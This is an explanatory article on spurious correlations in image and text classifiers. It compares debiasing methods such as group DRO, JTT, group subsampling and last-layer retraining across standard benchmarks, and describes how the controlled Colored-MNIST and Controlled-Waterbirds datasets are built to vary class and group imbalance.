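# Controlled synthetic datasets for measuring how class and group imbalance affect debiasing

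## Groups, spurious attributes and what debiasing tries to fix

An image classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. It learns from labelled examples and can use any feature that helps predict the label in them, including features unrelated to what the label means. For example, a classifier trained on bird photographs may sort them largely by scenery, since gulls mostly appear over water and woodpeckers mostly appear among trees. Machine learning researchers call such an association between a label and an unrelated feature a spurious correlation. A classifier that depends on one does well on pictures that resemble its training data and poorly on pictures that break the pattern, such as a gull in a forest.

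Debiasing methods are training procedures meant to reduce this dependence. How well they work may depend on how rare the images that break the spurious correlation are. Controlled synthetic datasets let an experimenter set that rarity by composing the images and choosing how many of each kind to include. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) uses three such datasets: Colored-MNIST, Controlled-Waterbirds and CIFAR10-MNIST.

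### Four groups of birds

The usual teaching example is the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.

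The bird type is the class, y. The background is the spurious attribute, a, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Features that do define the label, such as the bird's shape, are core features. A group, g = (y, a), is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Within a class, the majority group follows the spurious correlation and the minority group breaks it.

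Take a training set of 4,000 images with the group sizes below, which Li and colleagues use in one setting of Controlled-Waterbirds.

| Class | Background | Role within the class | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | Majority | 1,800 |
| Waterbird | Land | Minority | 200 |
| Landbird | Water | Minority | 200 |
| Landbird | Land | Majority | 1,800 |

Papers define majority groups slightly differently. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) formally defines them as only the largest groups in the whole training set. Under that definition, a group that follows the correlation can count as a minority group when its class is much smaller than the other. The within-class definition avoids this and separates the imbalance between classes from the imbalance within them.

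### Putting numbers on the imbalance

The class imbalance ratio is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller class. Each class in the table has 2,000 images, so the ratio is 2,000 / 2,000 = 1. Doubling both landbird groups would raise it to 4,000 / 2,000 = 2 without changing the mix of backgrounds within each class.

The group imbalance ratio describes the inside of one class: the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group. For 1,800 majority and 200 minority images it is 200 / 1,800, or about 0.11. The minority share divides the same 200 images by the whole class, which gives 200 / 2,000 = 0.10. Either number determines the other. With r for the group imbalance ratio and s for the minority share,

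s = r / (1 + r) and r = s / (1 − s).

The ratio r and the share s are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when imbalance is strong. They diverge as the groups even out, and at perfect balance r is 1 while s is 0.5. Li and colleagues give a group imbalance ratio of 0.1 for a Colored-MNIST set of 10,000 images with equally sized classes, but they do not define the term. Each class has about 455 minority images if 0.1 is the ratio r, or 500 if it is the share s. The difference is small here, but anyone repeating an experiment has to choose one reading.

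The two imbalance ratios are also easy to misread because the class imbalance ratio grows as the classes become less equal, while the group imbalance ratio shrinks as the groups become less equal. Many papers report the strength of the correlation instead. The 95% correlation strength in Waterbirds corresponds to a minority share of 0.05 and a group imbalance ratio of about 0.053 in each class.

### Why a good average can go with a failing group

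Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n training examples and a loss ℓ that is large when the prediction is wrong, ERM looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Every image has the same weight, so a group counts in proportion to its size. A classifier that classified the birds by background alone would be right on 3,600 of the 4,000 images in the table, an average accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy on both minority groups would be zero.

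Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups on the test set:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of Pr( f(x) = y | g ).

Several papers state the same quantity as worst-group error, the highest error rate over groups, which is one minus this number.

Real classifiers fall between the background-only rule and a sound one. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) reports that an ERM classifier on Waterbirds reached 99.3% accuracy on landbirds over land and 96.3% on waterbirds over water, but 73.3% on landbirds over water and 72.6% on waterbirds over land. Its average accuracy was still 97.3%. The two minority groups make up about 5% of the training images, so if the average weights groups by those proportions, errors on a little over a quarter of the minority images lower it by only about 1.3 percentage points.

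Large networks trained with ERM fit the minority examples in the training set, even though those examples carry little weight. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the minority images, but its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 60.0%. The network had fitted the training images of waterbirds on land in a way that did not generalize to new ones.

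In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation based on memorization, meaning fitting a training example through its accidental details. A network large enough to fit every training example can do so in different ways, and they hypothesize that training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. In the table above, a network that classifies by the background has 400 exceptions to memorize. A network that classifies by the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to read, whatever the background. If that were one image in five, it would have 800 exceptions, so using the background would require less memorization. With equal groups, using the background would leave 2,000 exceptions and lose that advantage.

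The same work includes a proof for a simplified linear model. The squared size of the weights needed for a solution based on the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while for a solution based on the core feature it grows with the size of the whole training set. Training tends toward solutions with small weights, so the model relies on the spurious feature when minority examples are rare enough. The theorem assumes that at most about one example in 2,000 belongs to a minority group, a far smaller share than in Waterbirds. The proof supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how rare minority examples must be for this to happen in a real network.

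### What the debiasing methods do

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues implement it by giving each group a weight, raising the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scaling each network update by the weight of its group. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the method needs strong regularization, meaning a penalty or early stopping that prevents a perfect fit to the training data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender, group DRO with default settings matched ERM at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. With a much stronger penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

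Group subsampling changes the training data but not the objective. The experimenter keeps the smallest group whole, discards images at random from every other group until all are the same size, and runs ERM on what remains. This leaves 800 of the 4,000 images in the table, and under 5% of the training set on Waterbirds. Even so, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found it only 1.7 points behind group DRO on average over four benchmarks. Reweighting keeps every image and gives the rare ones more weight. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues (2020), as large models grew larger, worst-group error rose under reweighting and fell under subsampling. Their account of memorization fits this result, since subsampling increases the proportion of exceptions in the data, while reweighting leaves it unchanged.

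Just Train Twice (JTT) does not use group labels in the training set. Liu and colleagues first train an ERM classifier for a limited number of passes through the data and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier on a dataset in which each of those images appears many times and every other image appears once. The method assumes that the first classifier, stopped early, will have learned to rely on the background and will fail mostly on images where the background is misleading. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the set. BAM, the method that Li and colleagues tested on the controlled datasets, is a similar two-stage method.

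Last-layer retraining starts from a different diagnosis. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ERM networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. The network trained at 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any minority images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could recognize the birds, but their final layer, which turns features into a decision, gave the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore keeps the trained network and replaces only the final layer, fitting the new one on a small held-out set with equal groups.

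This diagnosis has limits. In an artificial task that pairs handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the core feature well when the digit predicted the label perfectly. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they improve worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. Hill and colleagues found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training data, but large gains when it was better balanced.

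### Where the group labels come in

A group label records an image's background as well as its class, and someone usually has to add it by hand. The methods differ in how much of this labelling they require. The table shows these requirements alongside two sets of worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues compiled one set mostly from earlier papers, and Idrissi and colleagues produced the other by rerunning the methods under a common tuning procedure.

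| Method | Group labels for training images | Group labels for validation images | Kirichenko and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Only if tuned for the worst group | 74.9% | 85.5% |
| JTT | No | Yes, for tuning | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | Yes, for tuning | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes, for tuning | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | No | Yes, for fitting the layer and for tuning | 92.9% | Not tested |

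Debiasing results can depend heavily on whether group labels are used with the validation set, the data held back for choosing settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method they compared lost between 10 and 24 points, averaged over four benchmarks, when they chose settings without group labels. They also found that ordinary training (ERM), tuned as carefully as the other methods, came within a tenth of a point of JTT on Waterbirds. Part of a debiasing method's apparent advantage may therefore come from how its developers chose the settings.

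An experimenter can hold tuning fixed, but the composition of a ready-made dataset is harder to control. Waterbirds, for example, has both class and group imbalance. Only 23% of its training images show waterbirds, and the JTT error set contained waterbirds over water at 2.4 times their rate in the training data, although these birds follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because waterbirds are the minority class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of JTT's success on this benchmark seems to come from correcting class imbalance. A single Waterbirds score cannot separate this effect from that of correcting group imbalance. Separating them requires an experiment that changes only one imbalance ratio and measures how a debiasing method responds.

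## Why the standard benchmarks cannot isolate an imbalance ratio

Researchers usually test debiasing methods on two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text benchmarks, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, a classifier labels online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. In MultiNLI, a classifier labels pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word, such as "no" or "never", because these words are more common in contradictions.

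The four benchmarks differ in their class and group imbalance ratios, but also in almost everything else, so comparing a method's results across them cannot show how it responds to each ratio.

### Group counts in the four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues counted the training examples in every group. The table uses their counts, but corrects the names of the Waterbirds groups.

| Benchmark | Class | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller / larger |
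|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 over land | 184 over water | 0.053 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 1,057 over water | 56 over land | 0.053 |
| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men | 0.934 |
| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men | 0.061 |
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 148,186 without an identity | 90,337 with one | 0.610 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 17,784 with an identity | 12,731 without one | 0.716 |
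| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation | 0.194 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation | 0.023 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation | 0.030 |

In seven of the nine classes, the last column is the group imbalance ratio. The exceptions are the non-blond class in CelebA and the contradictions in MultiNLI, where the smaller group follows the spurious correlation. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, so non-blond men follow the correlation between gender and hair colour, but non-blond women outnumber them because the dataset has more women. An experimenter who sets the group sizes can avoid this ambiguity.

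The benchmarks also differ as wholes:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 269,038 | 206,175 |
| Class imbalance ratio | 3.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 12,731 | 1,521 |
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Input | Images | Images | Text | Text |
| Usual pretrained model | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | BERT | BERT |

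Researchers start from a ResNet-50 network trained on photographs for the image benchmarks and from a BERT language model for the text benchmarks, so switching from images to text also changes the model. The spurious attributes probably differ in difficulty too, since a background fills much of a picture while a negation is one word in a sentence. Of the four benchmarks, only Waterbirds has validation and test sets with a different group balance from its training set.

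Group sizes can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. Hill and colleagues point out that CivilComments has two versions in use, one that merges all identities into a single attribute and one that keeps them separate. The counts above are for the merged version. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses eight separate identities and lists 148,304 training examples, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

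### Which birds are rare

Idrissi and colleagues' table lists 3,682 waterbirds and 1,113 landbirds, with landbirds over water as the smallest group. This conflicts with the original description of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues placed 5% of the waterbirds on land and reported 56 training images in that group, which implies about 56 / 0.05 = 1,120 waterbirds. If there were 3,682 waterbirds, the group would have 184 images. The counts are therefore right, but the table swaps "land" and "water" in the names of both the birds and the backgrounds.

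The swap is easy to miss because it leaves every ratio unchanged. The wrong shares have since spread to the documentation of other benchmark work, which lists waterbirds as 76.8% of the images instead of 23.2%. The mistake matters when someone explains a result by the size of a class. For example, class imbalance could not explain the excess of waterbirds over water in the JTT error set if the names were swapped.

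Hill and colleagues also note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, which they leave uncorrected, as is standard. In a group of 56 images, one wrong label affects almost 2% of the images.

### Waterbirds and CelebA side by side

Waterbirds and CelebA come closest to a matched pair, since both have two classes and researchers use the same pretrained network for both. Their smallest groups also make up similar shares of their classes, with waterbirds over land at 5.0% of the waterbirds and blond men at 5.7% of the blond faces. But CelebA has 1,387 blond men, about 25 times as many as the 56 waterbirds over land in Waterbirds.

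The number of examples in a group can matter separately from the group's share of its class. In one version of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues assume that the gap between a group's training loss and test loss is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group. If the constant were the same for Waterbirds and CelebA, the gap for waterbirds over land would be about five times the gap for blond men. This rule is a heuristic, but the smallest group in Waterbirds did have a larger accuracy gap than the largest group. With a strong penalty on the weights, group DRO was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point less accurate in the largest. A penalty large enough to control overfitting on CelebA was also too weak for Waterbirds, where they used one ten times larger.

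*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists results in which JTT beats ERM by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 points on CelebA. The gain could be larger on CelebA because its smallest group is larger, its classes are more imbalanced, or its non-blond faces are split almost evenly between men and women. It could also come from the task itself, or from ERM leaving more room for improvement. No benchmark differs from CelebA in only one of these respects, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

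The gains themselves also depend on who ran the experiment. When Idrissi and colleagues ran both methods, JTT gained 0.1 points over ERM on Waterbirds and lost 4.1 points on CelebA. Most of the change came from the ERM baseline, whose worst-group accuracy varies widely between papers:

| ERM results from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
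| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |

Differences in tuning probably explain much of this spread. Sagawa and colleagues trained until the network fitted the training data. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings and chose among them without group labels. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 and used group labels to choose the settings and to decide when to stop training. On MultiNLI, the four results are within about two points of each other, so the choice of baseline matters far more on the image benchmarks.

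Liu and colleagues report 72.6% for ERM on Waterbirds, and the BAM paper by Li and colleagues uses the same figure as its baseline. Ye and colleagues list BAM at 89.1%, which is 16.5 points above that baseline but only 3.6 points above the ERM result of Idrissi and colleagues. Neither difference measures how BAM responds to imbalance.

### Tuning every method in the same way

Idrissi and colleagues removed one source of variation by giving every method the same number of tuning attempts. They compared ERM, JTT and group DRO with four simple balancing methods, which subsample or reweight either groups or classes. Their reweighting draws rare examples more often instead of weighting them more heavily in the loss.

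For each method and benchmark, they drew 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and trained each combination five times. They then kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracies in percent. The last column shows how many points the average fell when they chose by average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels.

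| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average | Loss without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
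| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 14.9 |

Most differences between similar methods are small. Idrissi and colleagues tested for differences separately among methods that use group labels in training and among those that don't. The only two clear exceptions they found were class subsampling's poor result on CivilComments and group DRO's lead on MultiNLI.

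Removing the validation group labels changes how the methods rank. After subtracting the losses, group subsampling is at 68.4% and group DRO at 65.6%, while JTT drops to 54.4%, below ERM at 57.9%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Yang and colleagues found that much of the loss from removing the labels is avoidable. On twelve datasets, they compared several selection rules with an ideal rule that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing by average accuracy fell 10.2 points short of the ideal rule, while choosing by worst-class accuracy, which also requires no group labels, fell 2.4 points short.

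The MultiNLI results give a rough idea of the noise in the comparison. The three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 training examples and should behave almost exactly like ERM. Yet its worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Most of that difference probably comes from the random draws of settings and variation between training runs. A gap of two or three points between other methods could have the same cause.

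With this in mind, consider how much class reweighting gained over ERM on each benchmark:

| | MultiNLI | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance ratio | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Gain from class reweighting | +0.4 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +6.2 |
| Gain from class subsampling | −2.7 | −3.1 | +0.2 | −10.1 |

Four benchmarks can't establish whether the class imbalance ratio affects the gain from class reweighting. The gain rises steadily with the ratio, as expected if the method works by correcting class imbalance, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. CelebA has faces instead of birds and a training set 34 times larger than that of Waterbirds, while CivilComments has text instead of images and uses a different pretrained model from CelebA. Three of the four gains are small enough to be noise, and class subsampling, which also equalizes the classes, shows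 no such trend.

### Measuring the differences between benchmarks

One response is to measure each kind of imbalance and look for patterns across a larger collection of datasets. Yang and colleagues did this with 12 datasets, 20 training methods and more than 10,000 trained models. They distinguished spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance, where some values of the attribute are much rarer than others. They also recorded whether the test set contains groups that are absent from training.

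For spurious correlation, they use the normalized mutual information between the attribute A and the class Y:

2 I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)).

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a quantity is, and I(A; Y) is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. The result is 0 when the attribute carries no information about the class and 1 when each determines the other. The measure of class imbalance is H(Y) divided by the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1 when all classes are equally common and less otherwise. Attribute imbalance is measured in the same way.

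| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation (higher is stronger) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Class balance (1 is equal) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Attribute balance (1 is equal) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The background in Waterbirds carries far more information about the class than the spurious attribute does in the other three benchmarks. A classifier that always guessed the most common class would be right on 76.8% of the Waterbirds training images, and one that used only the background would be right on 95%. In CelebA, a classifier that always guessed "not blond" would be right on 85.1% of the images, and knowing the person's gender wouldn't improve on that, because most women in the dataset aren't blond either.

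The measures don't separate the two imbalance ratios. If Waterbirds had equal classes and kept its 5% minority share, its spurious correlation score would rise from 0.67 to 0.71, although the group imbalance within each class would be the same. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures ignore how easily a model can detect the attribute, and a model can't exploit a correlation with an attribute it can't detect. Their published mutual information appears to be in nats and their entropies in bits. The normalized scores are correct, but combining the two published columns directly gives about 0.46 for Waterbirds instead of 0.67.

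Yang and colleagues then grouped the datasets by their dominant kind of shift and compared the results. Retraining the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points where spurious correlation dominated and 11.9 points where class imbalance dominated, but made no difference where attribute imbalance dominated. This is useful evidence about where such methods tend to help, but the datasets include photographs, chest X-rays and clinical notes, so comparing the groups has the same weakness as comparing two benchmarks.

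### Why group DRO did best on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0%, 8.4 points above the next method. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that it did so because the spurious correlation is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features to do well. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 examples to do this. Group reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model has seen only some of the majority examples by then. Group DRO can adjust its weights to correct a mild correlation without discarding as much data.

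The explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence. Idrissi and colleagues give one example, a sentence pair they describe as cherry-picked, in which group DRO detected an important word that the balancing methods missed.

CivilComments counts against the simplest version of the conjecture, that a mild spurious correlation is enough to favour group DRO. Its correlation is even weaker than MultiNLI's, and the group counts of the merged version that Idrissi and colleagues used also give a score of about 0.02. Group DRO should therefore have done best there too, but it reached 69.9%, slightly below group reweighting at 72.0% and group subsampling at 71.8%.

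The conjecture could still hold, because group subsampling keeps 19% of the training data on CivilComments and only 4% on MultiNLI, so balancing may do less harm on CivilComments. But CivilComments also differs from MultiNLI in having two classes instead of three, a class imbalance ratio of 7.8 instead of 1.0, and more than eight times as many examples in its smallest group. Any of these differences could explain why group DRO no longer comes out ahead.

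Testing the conjecture would require a series of training sets in which the spurious correlation ranges from mild to strong while the task, model, class sizes and total number of examples stay the same. If the conjecture is right, the advantage of group DRO over balancing should shrink as the correlation gets stronger. Each standard benchmark provides only one point in such a series, and no two benchmarks belong to the same series.

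## Building Colored-MNIST, Controlled-Waterbirds and CIFAR10-MNIST

Li and colleagues built three controlled datasets because class and group ratios differ widely across the standard benchmarks. For each dataset, they took labelled images, added one of two values of a spurious attribute to each image, and chose how many images to put in each of the four resulting groups. The spurious attribute is the colour of a digit in Colored-MNIST, the background behind a bird in Controlled-Waterbirds, and a handwritten digit joined to a photograph of a vehicle in CIFAR10-MNIST.

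Li and colleagues describe one setting of Colored-MNIST, eight of Controlled-Waterbirds and six of CIFAR10-MNIST. Their descriptions omit some choices needed to build the datasets. In some cases, the number of images in the source dataset determines which choice is possible.

### Colored-MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues put digits 0 to 4 in class 0 and digits 5 to 9 in class 1, then colour each digit red or green so that the colour correlates with the class. A colour image has red, green and blue channels, so a digit can be coloured by copying it into the red or green channel and leaving the other two empty.

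Their setting has 10,000 images, a class imbalance ratio of 1.0 and a group imbalance ratio of 0.1. Each class has about 455 minority images if the group imbalance ratio is minority to majority, or 500 if it is the minority share of the class. Their other datasets don't settle which definition applies. The most imbalanced Controlled-Waterbirds setting has 200 minority and 1,800 majority images per class, so the minority share is exactly 0.1. In CIFAR10-MNIST, the corresponding groups have 400 and 4,000 images, so the minority-to-majority ratio is exactly 0.1.

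Using the minority-to-majority ratio, a builder could make the dataset in three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 images of each digit from MNIST.
2. Choose a colour for each class, such as red for class 0 and green for class 1.
3. For each digit, give 909 images the colour of their class and the other 91 the opposite colour.

Li and colleagues don't say that they used equal numbers of each digit, but doing so keeps the groups from differing by accident. If the green images in class 0 were mostly 1s, a classifier's accuracy on that group would partly depend on how easy 1s are to recognize.

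MNIST has about 35,000 images in each class, and the builder can give any of them either colour. The source data therefore barely restricts the group sizes, and the total of 10,000 is a design choice.

### Other datasets called Colored MNIST

Li and colleagues cite an earlier dataset with the same classes and colours, but its construction differs in two ways. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) first label each image based on its digit and flip that label with probability 0.25. They then choose the colour that matches the final label, but switch to the other colour with probability p. They set p to 0.2 in one part of the training data, 0.1 in another, and 0.9 in the test data.

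A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right on at most 75% of the images, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses only the colour is right on 80% of the images in one training part and 90% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images. In the experiment, ordinary training (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A network that saw only grayscale images reached 73.0% on the test data.

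Li and colleagues mention no label noise, and they split one pool of images 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, so the colours follow the same pattern in all three. Without noise, shape predicts the label perfectly and colour predicts it correctly for about 90% of the images. A network that relies on colour in this version does so because colour is easier to learn, while in the 2019 version colour is also the better predictor during training. Average test accuracy reveals reliance on colour in the 2019 version, but detecting it in Li and colleagues' version requires worst-group accuracy.

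Label noise also changes what counts as a good result. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that group DRO reaches 73.1% worst-group accuracy on a two-colour version with 25% noise. That is close to the 75% limit but would be a poor result on a dataset with correct labels.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose that 10% of the images in each class have the opposite colour. If the builder flips a quarter of the labels before colouring, the minority share stays at 0.10, because the colours follow the final labels. If the builder flips them afterwards, every flip moves an image from a majority group to a minority group or the other way round, and the expected minority share becomes

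0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.30.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use a version of Colored-MNIST with ten classes and ten colours. They draw the ten colours at random, pair each digit with one, and randomly vary the colour of every image slightly. For each digit, a proportion q of the images (between 95% and 99.5%) has the paired colour, and each of the other nine colours has a proportion of (1 − q) / 9.

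Ten digits and ten colours create 100 groups instead of four, and most of them are very small. The 60,000 training images include about 6,000 of each digit. At q = 0.95, about 300 images of each digit have one of the nine other colours, or about 33 per group. At q = 0.995, only about three images remain per group. Unlike plain red and green, the ten-colour version allows control over how easily a network can tell the colours apart. Nam and colleagues do this by varying the standard deviation of the colour noise from 0.005 to 0.05.

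| Version | Classes | Colours | Label noise | Minority share in training | Colours in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0–4 and 5–9 | 2 | None mentioned | About 0.1 | Same pattern as training |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 0–4 and 5–9 | 2 | 25% | 0.2 and 0.1 | Reversed |
| Jo and colleagues | 0–4 and 5–9 | 2 | 25% | 0.2 | Reversed |
| Nam and colleagues | Ten digits | 10 | None mentioned | 0.005 to 0.05 | Every digit equally often in every colour |

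Other papers change the task. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) separates even digits from odd ones and includes a version with the colour on the background. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a reversed task in which the colour is the reliable feature and the digit is spurious. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) has a version that assigns colours at random and creates the correlation by including matching and mismatched images with different probabilities. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) changes the test, taking the worst accuracy over ten randomly drawn test settings.

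Published descriptions of the 2019 Colored-MNIST dataset differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) lists two training parts of 30,000 images each, while *Fishr* (2021) describes a batch of 25,000 images as half of the dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues colour most of class 1 red, but *Fishr* describes most of it as green. Swapping the colours probably has little effect on the results, but changing the number of images could affect them.

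A small error makes the recipe for Jo and colleagues' version unusable as printed. In their training set, class 1 has two red images for every eight green ones, and they state that the test set reverses this correlation. But they give a red-to-green test ratio of 0:1 for class 1, which would make every class 1 image green. They probably meant 9:1, to mirror the 1:9 they give for class 0.

### How many birds are available for Controlled-Waterbirds

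Waterbirds labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird according to its species. Jo and colleagues list 17 kinds of waterbird, including albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins, and all other birds in the source collection count as landbirds. Li and colleagues build Controlled-Waterbirds from Waterbirds images and keep the same definitions of the majority groups, which are waterbirds over water and landbirds over land.

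They say they chose majority groups of 1,800 images because of the size of the original dataset. Their minority groups have at most 800. The benchmark's training set is too small for either number. Even with the validation set added, there are only 1,190 waterbirds over water and 189 over land, so the images must come from all three of its original splits.

Jo and colleagues give the group counts for the training and validation sets, but only the total for the test set, which is 5,794 images. The estimates below assume the test set has the same mix of groups as the validation set.

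| Original split | Waterbirds over water | Waterbirds over land | Landbirds over water | Landbirds over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,057 | 56 | 184 | 3,498 |
| Validation | 133 | 133 | 466 | 467 |
| Test (estimated) | 640 | 640 | 2,250 | 2,260 |
| All images (estimated) | 1,830 | 830 | 2,900 | 6,220 |

The groups are capped at 1,800 and 800 because there are only about 1,830 waterbirds over water and 830 over land. Many more landbirds are available, but using them would make the classes unequal.

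The totals also show that 1,800 is the size of a group before Li and colleagues split it into training, validation and test sets. If 1,800 were only the 70% used for training, the whole group would need about 2,570 images, far more than the benchmark has.

With 1,800 waterbirds over water, the group imbalance ratio for waterbirds cannot rise much above 800 / 1,800, or 0.44. A builder could balance the two backgrounds by reducing both groups to about 830 images. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds would allow larger groups, but there are only about 2,660 waterbirds in total, so each group could have at most 1,330 unless the builder reused some birds.

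### The eight Controlled-Waterbirds settings

Li and colleagues vary the group sizes in three ways. In one series, the classes are equal in size and the minority groups grow from 200 to 800 images. In another, the smaller class has groups of 200 and 1,400 images, and the class imbalance ratio rises from 1 to 3. The third is a single mixed setting where both the classes and the groups within them are unequal.

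| Setting | Waterbirds over water | Waterbirds over land | Landbirds over water | Landbirds over land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority groups of 200 | 1,800 | 200 | 200 | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| Minority groups of 400 | 1,800 | 400 | 400 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| Minority groups of 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Minority groups of 800 | 1,800 | 800 | 800 | 1,800 | 5,200 |
| Class ratio 1 | 1,400 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
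| Class ratio 2 | 1,400 | 200 | 400 (assumed) | 2,800 (assumed) | 4,800 |
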